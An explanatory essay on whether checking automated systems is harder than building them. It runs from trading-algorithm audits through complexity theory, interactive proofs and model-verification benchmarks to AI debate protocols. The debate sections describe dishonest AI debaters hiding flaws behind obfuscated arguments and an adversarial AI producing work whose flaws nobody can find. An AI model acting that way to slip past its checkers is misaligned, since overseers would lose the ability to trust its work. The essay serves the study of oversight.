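# How hard it is to audit and monitor automated AI systems, compared with building them

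## What is being compared when auditing is set against building?

An automated system is software, or any process involving computation, that determines outcomes or helps people make decisions. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) takes this definition from a White House document and is concerned with systems that screen job applicants, score credit and evaluate loan applications. Most people who rely on such a system did not build it, and they usually want someone to check it. The checker may be the builder's own staff, a hired auditor, a regulator or another piece of software. The question of whether checking a system is as hard as building it arises in computer science, software engineering and regulation. Answers differ partly because "checking" can mean several tasks and "hard" can refer to several kinds of effort or expense.

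To see the differences, suppose a trading firm has built a market-making algorithm and someone else has to check it. A market maker continually posts two prices for the same asset, a lower one at which it will buy (the bid) and a higher one at which it will sell (the ask), and earns the gap between them. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a trader with a bid at 99.50 and an ask at 101.00, each for 100 units, who makes 1.50 × 100 = 150 if both orders execute. If only one executes, the trader is left with an inventory, positive or negative, whose value moves with the market. Other traders may also know more than the market maker and trade with it just when its price is wrong. The algorithm therefore has to keep changing its quotes. *Market Making with Stochastic Liquidity Demand* (2021) describes high-frequency market makers as submitting numerous orders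 and cancelling them shortly afterwards.

### Terms

A *specification* is a statement of what a system must or must not do, precise enough to check against. "Never hold more than 1,000 units, long or short" is a specification for the market maker. "Trade responsibly" is too vague to be one, because two honest checkers could read the same day's orders and disagree about whether the market maker had complied.

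*Verification* means establishing that an output or a whole system meets its specification. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the word in nearly the same sense in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, where it means confirming that a specific claim or property is true. An *audit* is an examination of a system and its records at a given time, usually by someone other than the builder. *Monitoring* is watching a system while it runs, in order to detect violations and act on them. An auditor might spend March with the firm's code, order logs and staff, whereas a monitor would follow the orders all year. The distinction matters because systems change, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. *Oversight* combines verification, audit and monitoring with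 the power to intervene. A regulator who could read every order but could not stop the algorithm would have monitoring without oversight.

Checkers also differ in what they can see. *Black-box access* lets a checker send inputs and see outputs, but not see the code, the training data or the weights (the numbers that a machine-learning model acquires in training). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three other kinds. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, and white-box access gives a full view. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the system, such as documentation, source code, training data and the builder's own test results. For the market maker, black-box access would mean running the algorithm against simulated markets and recording its quotes. Someone who only watches the exchange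 has less access than that, because they cannot choose the inputs.

### Four tasks for one algorithm

The smallest task is to check one output. If a trading algorithm sends an order to buy 100 units at 99.50, the checker only has to compare the order with the firm's limits on size, price and position. These three comparisons require no knowledge of the strategy.

This may not hold under a different specification, such as a rule that the algorithm must quote sensible prices. *Integrating Tick-level Data and Periodical Signal for High-frequency Market Making* (2023) gives the example of an asset with a true fair price of $90, which a market maker estimates at between $95 and $105. It bids $90 and asks $105, and perhaps only the bid executes. A checker can't see the mistake from the order alone. To catch it before the trade, the checker needs a better estimate of the asset's value than the algorithm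 has, and estimating value is a large part of what the firm built the algorithm to do. Waiting to see where the price goes is only a limited help, because a trade's profit or loss doesn't reliably show whether the quote was sound.

Verifying a system's behaviour on all inputs is a much bigger task, because it covers orders that the algorithm has not sent yet. Suppose we want to verify that the algorithm never exceeds its inventory limit of 1,000 units. Even in a toy market where the price can only rise, fall or stay put at each step, twenty steps allow 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, different histories, and the algorithm could respond differently to each. Casper and colleagues point out that AI systems in general have too many possible inputs for anyone to understand them completely from inputs and outputs alone. Testers therefore have to sample. Model checking, a technique from the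 mathematical study of programs, avoids sampling. A program searches a formal model of the system (a mathematical description of its possible behaviours) for any behaviour that breaks the stated property and, as *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) explains, returns that behaviour as a counterexample. But the guarantee covers only the model, so somebody has to write the model and then show that it matches the code that trades.

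A change of design can make the inventory limit easy to check again. Suppose every order must pass through a small limiter. For a buy order, the limiter adds up the current holding, all open buy orders and the new order, and blocks the new order if the total exceeds 1,000. It does the matching sum for sales. Provided the limiter's figures are right and no order can go around it, the holding stays within the limit whatever the rest of the algorithm does. The checker then has to verify only a few lines of code instead of a trading strategy. It is hard to see how a limiter could enforce "never contribute to a market crash", because the effect of an order depends on what every other trader does next.

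Watching the algorithm as it runs takes less work than sampling or proof, because only one of those 3.5 billion histories actually happens. Computer scientists call the formal version runtime verification. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) lists its two main activities as creating a monitor from a specification and evaluating traces, the records of a system's events, against that monitor. If someone has written the property in a formal language, software can translate it into a monitor automatically, as *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) describes. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a working-group report on the field, describes the method as accepting limited coverage in return for very precise information about the run being monitored.

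Some specifications are unsuitable for monitoring. A breach of the inventory limit happens at a definite moment, but a monitor can never establish a breach of "every order eventually executes or gets cancelled", because the missing cancellation could still arrive. Adding a one-second deadline would let a monitor check the rule. For this sort of reason, *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* treats the properties that runtime verification can check as a strict subset of those that model checking can. *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*, part of the EU's directive on financial markets, contains an intermediate case. It requires market-making firms to quote buy and sell prices for a set share of trading hours, so a monitor may have to run until the close before anyone knows whether a firm has complied.

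Many monitors apply no exact rule but sort behaviour into suspicious and harmless, making mistakes in both directions. The *detection rate* is the share of real violations that a monitor flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are real violations. If the market maker sends a million orders in a day and 100 of them belong to a manipulative scheme, the base rate is 0.01%. A monitor that flags 90 of the 100 has a detection rate of 90%, but most of its alarms may still be false because violations are so rare. These terms also apply to audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, with its own rates of wrongly accusing and wrongly clearing a system.

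A checker who has every order on file may still be unable to establish why the algorithm acted. US law prohibits spoofing, which is bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?* (Brogaard, Li and Yang, 2023) gives an example in which the best bid is $99 and the best ask is $100. A trader who wants to buy at a lower price posts a genuine order to buy at $98.75, then a large order to sell at a price between $99 and $100. Other traders read the large order as selling pressure and lower their prices. The genuine order executes, and the trader cancels the large one before anyone can trade against it.

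An honest market maker, like a spoofer, keeps orders on both sides and cancels many of them within moments. The difference is the reason for cancelling. Under the CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), guidance from the US futures regulator, neither reckless trading nor a good-faith cancellation counts as spoofing. Brogaard and colleagues call it "very challenging" to separate spoofing from market making in data. Their records covered 127 Canadian stocks and identified each trader by a code. They applied six filters, one of which requires the trader to cancel the suspect order within a second of the genuine order's execution or cancellation. On average they found 128 attempted spoofing orders per stock per day, five of them successful. They accept that filters this strict undercount. Order records also do not contain motives, so the figures can only count conduct consistent with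 spoofing.

Access to a system's internals can make this hard question easy. A line of code that cancels the large sell order as soon as the small buy order executes would be strong evidence of what the programmer meant, although a strategy that a machine has learned from data may contain no such line. Farley and Lansang imagine an insurer whose AI system sets premiums. By submitting test applications, an auditor finds that customers in certain parts of town consistently get higher rates. The auditor needs access to the insurer's systems to find the cause, which is old accident data from a time when more young drivers lived there. Cen and Alur describe a real case from around 2017, when a formula in Facebook's News Feed ranking gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes", which unintentionally amplified emotional content. Facebook did not detect the resulting problems until 2019. An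 auditor with access to the training procedure could have read the weight and asked the company to justify it.

### The kinds of cost

Building the market maker took the firm computation, data, expert labour and time. Checking it takes the same resources plus access to information, though the proportions can be very different.

A check that needs little computation can need an impractical amount of labour if people do it by hand. If the algorithm sends a million orders a day and a limit check takes a microsecond, checking all of them uses one second of computing. A person who spent ten seconds on each order would need about 2,800 hours, or nearly 350 working days, to check one day's orders. Skilled people can therefore write the check, but it isn't practical for them to apply it to every order themselves.

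Some costs are one-off, and others recur on every decision. The firm pays for the limit check on every order. It pays once for a proof that the limiter works, and can spread that cost over every order the limiter handles, as long as nobody changes the code. If the firm retunes its strategy every week, an audit of the strategy becomes a weekly expense. Comparisons between auditing and building go wrong when they mix one-off and recurring costs. For example, a monitor that costs a tenth of a cent per order costs $250,000 a year at a million orders a day over 250 trading days, which is easy to miss when the per-order cost is set against a development budget.

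Access differs from the other resources an audit needs because the checker often cannot buy it, and depends on the builder to grant it or the law to compel it. Brogaard and colleagues could match suspect orders to genuine ones because their data identified the traders, and they attribute the scarcity of empirical research on spoofing to the scarcity of such data. More computing power would be a poor substitute, although they cite one attempt to detect spoofing from public order books. Builders also have a reason to withhold access. Cen and Alur observe that, resources aside, the stronger an auditor's access, the closer the auditor comes to being able to reproduce the system from scratch, and a trading firm whose business depends on its strategy will be reluctant to allow that. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access, and more where the evidence requires it,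 while Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit. The disagreement narrows once the task is specified, because outputs are enough to check an order against a limit but not to establish intent.

Time should be counted separately from money because spending more does not always extend a deadline. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release but received four. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, 20 or more are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment.

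The time and money needed for all of this also depend on how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to become slower and more expensive as auditors verify more of a company's statements directly, with the eventual aim of ruling out deception as well as error. Before reading the trading firm's logs, for example, an auditor who doesn't trust them must establish that they are complete and that the code on the firm's server is the code that traded.

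### Why the answer matters

If checking takes little work, a small auditor can oversee a large developer. For example, an exchange can enforce order-size limits on firms that price assets far better than it does, because it only has to compare two numbers. If checking takes a lot of work, the auditor needs resources comparable with the builder's, the builder's cooperation, or limits on what the builder may build.

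Each of these options has a drawback. To match the builder's resources, an auditor that earns nothing from trading would have to hire much the same people and buy much the same data. Relying on cooperation lets the builder set the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over the outsiders who evaluate their models. He wants the law to require such evaluations and to say how extensive they must be. The cost of limiting what can be built depends on the limit. Sending every order through a small limiter would cost the trading firm very little, but a rule that it may trade only on strategies simple enough for a regulator to verify in full could exclude most of its profitable ones.

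## When is checking an answer cheaper than producing it?

For a single output, the question is whether checking a given answer takes less computation than producing one. Mathematicians have proved that it does for sorting. Sorting a million items by comparing them in pairs takes at least 18 million comparisons in the worst case, while confirming that a list of a million items is in order takes 999,999. Most of the problems people care about have no such proof.

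### Answers that come with a certificate

Suppose a university has to fit 60 exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. There are 3<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup>, possible timetables. Some methods avoid trying most of them, but no known method is fast on every such problem as the number of exams grows. Checking a proposed timetable is easy by comparison, because at most 1,770 pairs of exams share a student, and the checker only has to confirm that the two exams in each pair are in different slots.

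The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems with this property. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a *certificate*, a reasonably short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, and no certificate passes the check when the answer is "no". Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. In the example, the certificate is the timetable. The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker could ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, which would mean that some solutions are far harder to find than to check. But nobody has proved it, so the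 gap between finding and checking an exam timetable is known only for the algorithms people have found so far.

NP also guarantees short, easily checked evidence only when the answer is yes. If no valid timetable exists, no known kind of short evidence would prove it in every case. Audits have the same problem. An auditor can show that a trading algorithm broke its position limit by producing the offending order, but no single order can show that it never will.

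### Checking with random tests

Some answers can be checked without a certificate. Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, or a billion for n = 1,000. Suppose a program claims that their product is C. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test such a claim without redoing the work. The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, computes Br, A(Br) and Cr, and compares the last two. Each of these three steps multiplies a matrix by a column, which takes n² multiplications, so the whole test takes about 3 million.

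If C is right, the two results always agree. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. The test misses the error only if Dr is zero in every row, including row i. With the other entries of r fixed, switching the jth entry from 0 to 1 changes row i of Dr by that nonzero entry of D, so at most one of the two settings can give zero. The test therefore misses an error at most half the time. Twenty tests with fresh random columns take about 60 million multiplications and miss an error with probability at most 1/2<sup>20</sup>, less than one in a million.

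This works even if the program is designed to cheat, as long as it has to commit to C before it has access to r. A program that had r in advance could return a wrong matrix that passes. The speed advantage is again relative to known methods. The fastest known algorithms for multiplying large matrices need roughly n<sup>2.37</sup> steps, and nobody has ruled out an algorithm that needs only about n².

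In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed such tests into a general theory called program checking. Their checker receives a program P and an input x, and it may also run P on other inputs. With high probability, it must accept if P is right on every input, and raise an alarm if P's answer on x is wrong, however P behaves on other inputs. Blum and Kannan also required the checker's running time, excluding calls to P, to grow more slowly than P's. Otherwise a second program for the same task would count as a checker, and it might well contain the same mistake.

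In one of their examples, P claims that two networks have different shapes, ignoring the labels on their nodes. The checker flips a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its labels, and asks P whether the copy has the same shape as the first network. If the shapes differ, a correct P can always tell which network the checker chose. If they are the same, the copy doesn't reveal the choice, and P's answer will disagree with it half the time. Twenty rounds again bring the chance of missing a false claim below one in a million, and the checker never has to work out for itself whether the networks match.

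### Evidence from an untrusted prover

In the network test, the suspect program's own answers supply the evidence. Interactive proofs extend this idea. An untrusted *prover* makes a claim and supplies evidence for it by exchanging messages with a *verifier*, which has limited computing power and checks the claim. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the standard definition, which requires completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim with high probability. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does.

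Such a verifier can check surprisingly hard claims. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes two well-known results. IP = PSPACE means that a polynomial-time verifier can check any computation that fits in a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. The PCP theorem shows that a prover can rewrite any NP certificate so that the verifier gets a meaningful check from just three randomly chosen bits.

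The first result assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, which no real system has. Doubly-efficient interactive proofs drop that assumption and let a customer check a computation done by an outside server. The server does a polynomial amount of work, and the check takes time roughly proportional to the length of the input. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), reviewing work that began with Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali, notes that every statement in NP can be checked with little computation if even a cheating prover has limited computing power. Researchers have also started to adapt interactive proofs to the outputs of trained models.

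All of this requires a claim with an exact mathematical definition. But a contract drafted by a language model is correct if competent people would judge it so, and the only way to find out is to ask them. In the theory, asking them amounts to querying a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem no longer hold in general once a computation can query a black box.

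### Debate between two AI systems

Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem by adding a second prover. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Their original analysis assumed both debaters had unlimited computing power, and the honest one might need an exponential number of steps to win. In doubly-efficient debate, one system commits to a step-by-step account of its reasoning, the other picks a step it disputes, and a person judges only that step.

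The basic theorem covers a computation that takes T steps and uses S memory. Up to constant factors, the honest debater needs T log T steps and the verifier needs S log T. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The result assumes that the reasoning exists in a form that a very patient person could check in full, and that both debaters can predict how people would judge each step. Either assumption may fail in practice.

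Writing out such reasoning in full can be a lot of work. A large change to a program would need documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to recursive debate, in which the debaters spell out only the part they dispute. The critic might first claim that one function returns the wrong value, then that a library call inside it misbehaves, and finally that the live system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation. The judge can check which version is running without reading the program.

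Recursive debate is vulnerable to a known weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that nobody can find the false one, even if both sides know there is one. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments arose in debate experiments without anyone planning them.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover still splits the claim into subclaims, but the estimator only has to give a probability for each. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If neither side can locate the flaw, the prover can't show that any probability is unreasonable, so the estimator wins. The theorem establishes completeness and soundness, as for interactive proofs. Completeness means that an honest prover wins against any estimator if it can split the problem into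 solvable subclaims in a *stable* way, meaning that small changes in their probabilities don't change the verdict. Soundness means that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation, and it doesn't require stability.

The stability requirement excludes some correct arguments. If a proof has 100 independent steps that must all hold, and the estimator gives each step a 99% probability, the whole proof has an estimated probability of 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. A true conclusion that has only fragile arguments like this will lose, so the protocol gives up some useful answers in exchange for safety. An early preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made the main result wrong. The July 2026 version corrects the definition.

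A second AI system may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* extends doubly-efficient protocols that need only one prover to computations that consult a black box. Hammond and Adam-Day review debate experiments with language models up to 2024. In one, judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser, but only slightly better than with no help. In another, training the debaters made judges more accurate, while training single advisers did not. The theorems assume that debaters play well, and the untrained models in the first experiment may have debated poorly.

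### Does the gap extend to the work people want from AI?

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, thinks that the gap between solving and checking largely decides what AI systems will learn to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* he lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A check takes no more than a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at once.
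4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, not only pass or fail them.

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify in this sense, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He acknowledges that some tasks take at least as long to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

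Wei adds that preparation can make a check take less work. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much an answer key helps. They had models grade answers to competition mathematics problems and compared the grades with those of a reliable rule-based checker, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the key and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored almost as well with the key, at 0.97, but someone first had to solve the problems to produce the key.

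How easily someone can verify that a system works depends on how "works" is specified. Wei writes that a layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, although a team of engineers needs years to build it. A layperson can see that photos load, but can't easily tell whether the site leaks passwords. Wei also offers as evidence that AI has so far solved most benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) and that nearly all the popular ones are easy to verify. This evidence is weakened by his own observation that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular.

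John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made this kind of selection his main point in 2022. He argued that people believe verification is easier than generation because they have NP problems in mind, and NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

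Christiano, one of the three people who proposed debate, replied that people's confidence comes from ordinary experience. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. He accepted that borderline cases can be very hard to judge, but thought the user doesn't have to judge them. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches high and gets one that is barely over six inches can ask for a taller pile. Someone who orders a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

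Wentworth answered that the real difficulty comes from having an adversary. He said that a reviewer can normally miss some errors without disaster, but few people would feel competent to review papers if a missed error carried the death penalty. Sending back doubtful cases doesn't help if the adversary is looking for work that seems fine but isn't. Christiano replied that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. He agreed that an attacker has an advantage, because the attacker can hide one flaw anywhere while the defender has to search everywhere. But he argued that a correct report of a flaw is usually easy to confirm, and that other AI systems can do the searching. He challenged Wentworth to produce a software vulnerability that people would struggle to recognise after someone had pointed it out. Wentworth thought the lack of examples proved little, because people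 would fail to notice the cases that mattered. He cited the unreliability of juries as a sign that people can't always follow a correct objection. Christiano replied that one can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and that in software a working attack proves the flaw is real.

The two agree that verification is sometimes harder than generation, and that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is harder than writing secure software. They also agree that many everyday tasks are easier to check than to do, though Wentworth thinks that people choose to delegate only those tasks. Neither claims that a checker could handle every possible input. They disagree about whether a capable AI system could produce bad work whose flaws nobody can find or explain to a person, and about how much damage the cases a checker misses would do.

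An answer can be much easier to check when its producer also supplies evidence. A product of two large primes is easy to make and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to recognise, but it is easy to check if its maker supplies the primes. Many programs that halt are also hard to recognise, but the people who wrote them can usually explain why they halt. Obfuscated arguments are a more serious difficulty for Christiano, because his reply requires someone to find the flaw before a person can confirm it. Prover-estimator debate deals with them much as he would, by rejecting arguments that nobody can assess. This makes checking practical by restricting what the system may submit, so some good work will be lost.

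### Do language models check better than they solve?

In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models check mathematical proofs, human experts took much longer to check proofs carefully than a model took to write them. Three leading models of the time wrote solutions to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts graded 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions and found 58% correct. The grading, which included several rounds of review, took more than 500 hours, or over two and a half hours per solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed at most about 15 minutes to write one.

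Pandit and colleagues next had 29 models grade the same steps. Their main score averages accuracy on correct steps and accuracy on wrong ones, so guessing earns 50%. GPT-5 scored 87% and GPT-4.1 scored 56%. The weaker models failed by approving nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B's scores imply it caught only about one wrong step in ten. Extra reasoning before the verdict helped a lot, but a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from a small model did not. Good checking therefore needed sustained work on each proof.

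The three models that wrote the solutions also graded their own work, and each labelled a larger share of steps correctly than it had solved correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that verifying is easier than solving, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can match its solving score without checking anything. If 58% of a model's steps are right and it marks every step "correct", it will agree with the experts 58% of the time. Any ability to spot errors would then raise its grading score above its solving score.

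The evidence that models recognise more than they can produce is better for plain facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models generally learned to judge whether a statement was true before they could supply the fact themselves, and they kept the ability to judge longer when training moved on to other material. GPT 5.4 showed the same pattern with basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Part of this difference comes from the form of the question, because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost no basketball scores. The model also relies on memory in both tasks, so its "check" adds no new evidence. When the researchers replaced a fact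 with a new version, the smaller models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one, so a checker of this sort could approve an answer that is years out of date.

A model may also have to write the specification, as when it writes the tests that decide whether other programs are correct. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this task with judging individual solutions, using 1,560 correct and 904 incorrect solutions to 164 programming problems. Four models from the Qwen2.5 family judged individual solutions fairly well, scoring between 0.74 and 0.90 on a measure where 1 is perfect. When the same models wrote test suites, the suites rejected 94% to 98% of the incorrect solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. Most of the faulty suites ran properly and used useful inputs, but the models had miscalculated what a correct program should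 return.

These models wrote each test suite in one pass, without extended reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 almost closed a similar gap on the simpler task of listing words that satisfy a stated rule, but its test suites did not improve. Omissions are also hard for a reviewer to spot. Chen and colleagues planted mistakes in answer keys and had models look for them. Net of false alarms, the models caught 30% of the entries that didn't belong and 9% of the missing ones, though the 9% was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

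Discarding any test suite that rejects a known correct solution makes the remaining suites more reliable. Those suites wrongly rejected at most 5% of other correct solutions, compared with 58% to 92% before filtering, but only 5% to 39% of suites passed the filter. Running the known solution to fill in the expected results made many of the others usable. Both methods need a correct solution, which nobody may have yet for a new problem.

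## When does verifying a whole system cost as much as building it?

To verify a whole system, a checker has to cover inputs that the system has not yet received. Several theorems show that this can take anywhere from a few thousand tests to more work than anyone could ever do, depending on the property being checked and on what the builder is free to do.

### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide a non-trivial behavioural property for every program. A behavioural property depends only on what a program does, such as whether it ever outputs an order for more than 1,000 units. Whether the code contains a certain line is not a behavioural property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

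A procedure that could always tell whether a program breaks the 1,000-unit order limit would also solve the halting problem. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q, discards Q's output and then outputs an order for 5,000 units. The new program breaks the limit if Q eventually stops, and outputs nothing if Q runs for ever. The procedure could therefore tell whether Q stops, which no algorithm can do for every Q.

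If a program breaks the limit, a checker can eventually find the offending order by running the program on more and more inputs, for longer and longer. But no method can confirm compliance for every program that complies. A later generalisation, the Rice–Shapiro theorem, implies that such a method would have to rely on the program's behaviour on finitely many inputs, and a program that stays within the limit on those inputs could still break it on another.

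This result rules out a checker that works for every program, but a checker may well be able to settle the question for one particular program. Practical tools either reject all programs they can't prove safe, including some safe ones, or pass all programs in which they find no fault, including some faulty ones. A builder who knows which proofs a tool can find may write code that the tool can check. The market maker's order limiter is such a program, because it does a few sums and then stops.

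Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. Real computers have finitely many states, and a trained neural network typically does a fixed number of arithmetic steps on an input of limited size, so in principle someone could verify it by trying every input. But a model that reads 100 numbers, each with 1,000 possible values, has 10<sup>300</sup> possible inputs, which is too many to try in practice.

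### What random testing can establish

Testing avoids this difficulty by measuring only average behaviour. Suppose a bank's model predicts whether borrowers will repay, and an auditor wants to know its error rate to within one percentage point. The auditor draws n past cases at random, runs the model on them and counts the mistakes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the measured rate is off by more than ε is at most 2e<sup>−2nε²</sup>. Setting ε to 0.01 and this bound to 5% gives n = ln 40 / 0.0002, or about 18,000 cases.

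The formula doesn't include the model's size, so the same 18,000 cases would be enough for a ten-line rule or a network with a trillion weights. As systems grow, this check therefore takes less work relative to building them. But an estimate ten times as precise needs 100 times as many cases, or about 1.8 million. The auditor also needs the right answer for every case. If an expert took five minutes to work out each one, 18,000 cases would take 1,500 hours.

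To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens in fewer than one in a million trials, an auditor needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If each trial had a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials would be about e<sup>−n/1,000,000</sup>, which falls to 5% at roughly n = 3 million. If the test plan allows one failure, the auditor needs about 4.7 million trials.

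Whether 3 million trials are feasible depends on what counts as a trial. A trading algorithm that sends a million orders a day reaches 3 million in three days, but those orders are not independent trials because they share the same three days of market conditions. If a trial has to be a whole trading day, 3 million of them would take about 12,000 years. A simulator could run through them much faster, but the result would hold for the simulated market, not necessarily the real one.

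Both calculations assume that future inputs will come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the test cases. If none of the sampled days included a crash, the measured error rate provides no direct evidence about how the model handles one. An attacker can break this assumption by finding one input that makes the model fail and sending it repeatedly, so a failure rate of one in a billion under random sampling can become 100% in use. Both calculations also assume that the model stays fixed, so the old count no longer applies if the bank retrains it.

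### Showing that a model is nearly the best of its class

A model's accuracy doesn't show whether its builder did a good job. In his lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (2026), Shafer describes a seller who offers a machine-learning model for $1,000,000 and reports 80% accuracy. A buyer with 18,000 labelled cases could confirm that figure. The buyer may also want to know whether a competent builder could have reached 95%, or whether 80% is about as good as anyone could do.

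Proof that the seller ran the promised training program would not show that the model is good. The seller may have used skewed data, or followed the procedure and still ended up with a poor model, as Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. They proposed a framework called PAC verification, named after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of learning from examples.

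The framework starts from a fixed class of models, such as all decision trees of a certain size. A model's *loss* is the probability that it mislabels a random case. An untrusted prover claims to have a model whose loss is within ε of the lowest in the class. The verifier has some random labelled cases, exchanges messages with the prover, and then accepts a model or rejects the claim. The protocol must be complete and sound, like any interactive proof, and Goldwasser and colleagues also require the honest prover to work efficiently.

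If the verifier knows that some model in the class makes no mistakes, simple testing is enough, because a model with a low error rate must then be close to the best. Verification is harder when the lowest achievable error rate is unknown. To accept a model that is wrong 20% of the time, the verifier then needs evidence that no other model in the class is much more accurate, and the class may contain far too many models to test.

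For simple classes of models, the prover can supply such evidence. Suppose each model approves loan applicants whose credit score is above some cut-off and rejects the rest. The seller points to two groups in the data. Applicants who scored below 500 and repaid are 10% of all cases, and applicants who scored above 700 and defaulted are another 10%. A cut-off below 500 wrongly approves everyone in the second group, and a cut-off of 500 or more wrongly rejects everyone in the first. Every cut-off is therefore wrong at least 10% of the time, and the buyer only has to check the sizes of the two groups, which takes a modest number of random cases.

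Goldwasser and colleagues extended this idea to models that combine d cut-offs, each for its own part of the scale. The prover describes d pairs of groups, and the verifier tests whether its own samples fit the whole description. The test takes about √d samples, whereas learning such a model takes about d. The guarantee is somewhat weaker, since the accepted model's loss may be up to twice the lowest in the class, plus ε.

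Verification can also use data that is easier to get than the data needed for learning. Some learning methods need to know the results for specific combinations of inputs that the learner chooses, which may require new experiments. Goldwasser and colleagues let the prover supply these results for a broad class of functions that includes decision trees. The verifier mixes in some combinations whose results it already knows from its random samples, so it is likely to catch a prover who lies.

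### How much data verification saves

How much data verification saves depends on ε, the permitted gap between the accepted model and the best one, and on the class's VC dimension, d, which measures how flexible the class is. VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model to match every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Single cut-offs have d = 1 because they can approve or reject any one applicant, but no cut-off can approve the lower scorer of two and reject the higher. A more flexible class can fit more accidental patterns, so learning needs more data to tell them from real ones, on the order of d/ε² samples.

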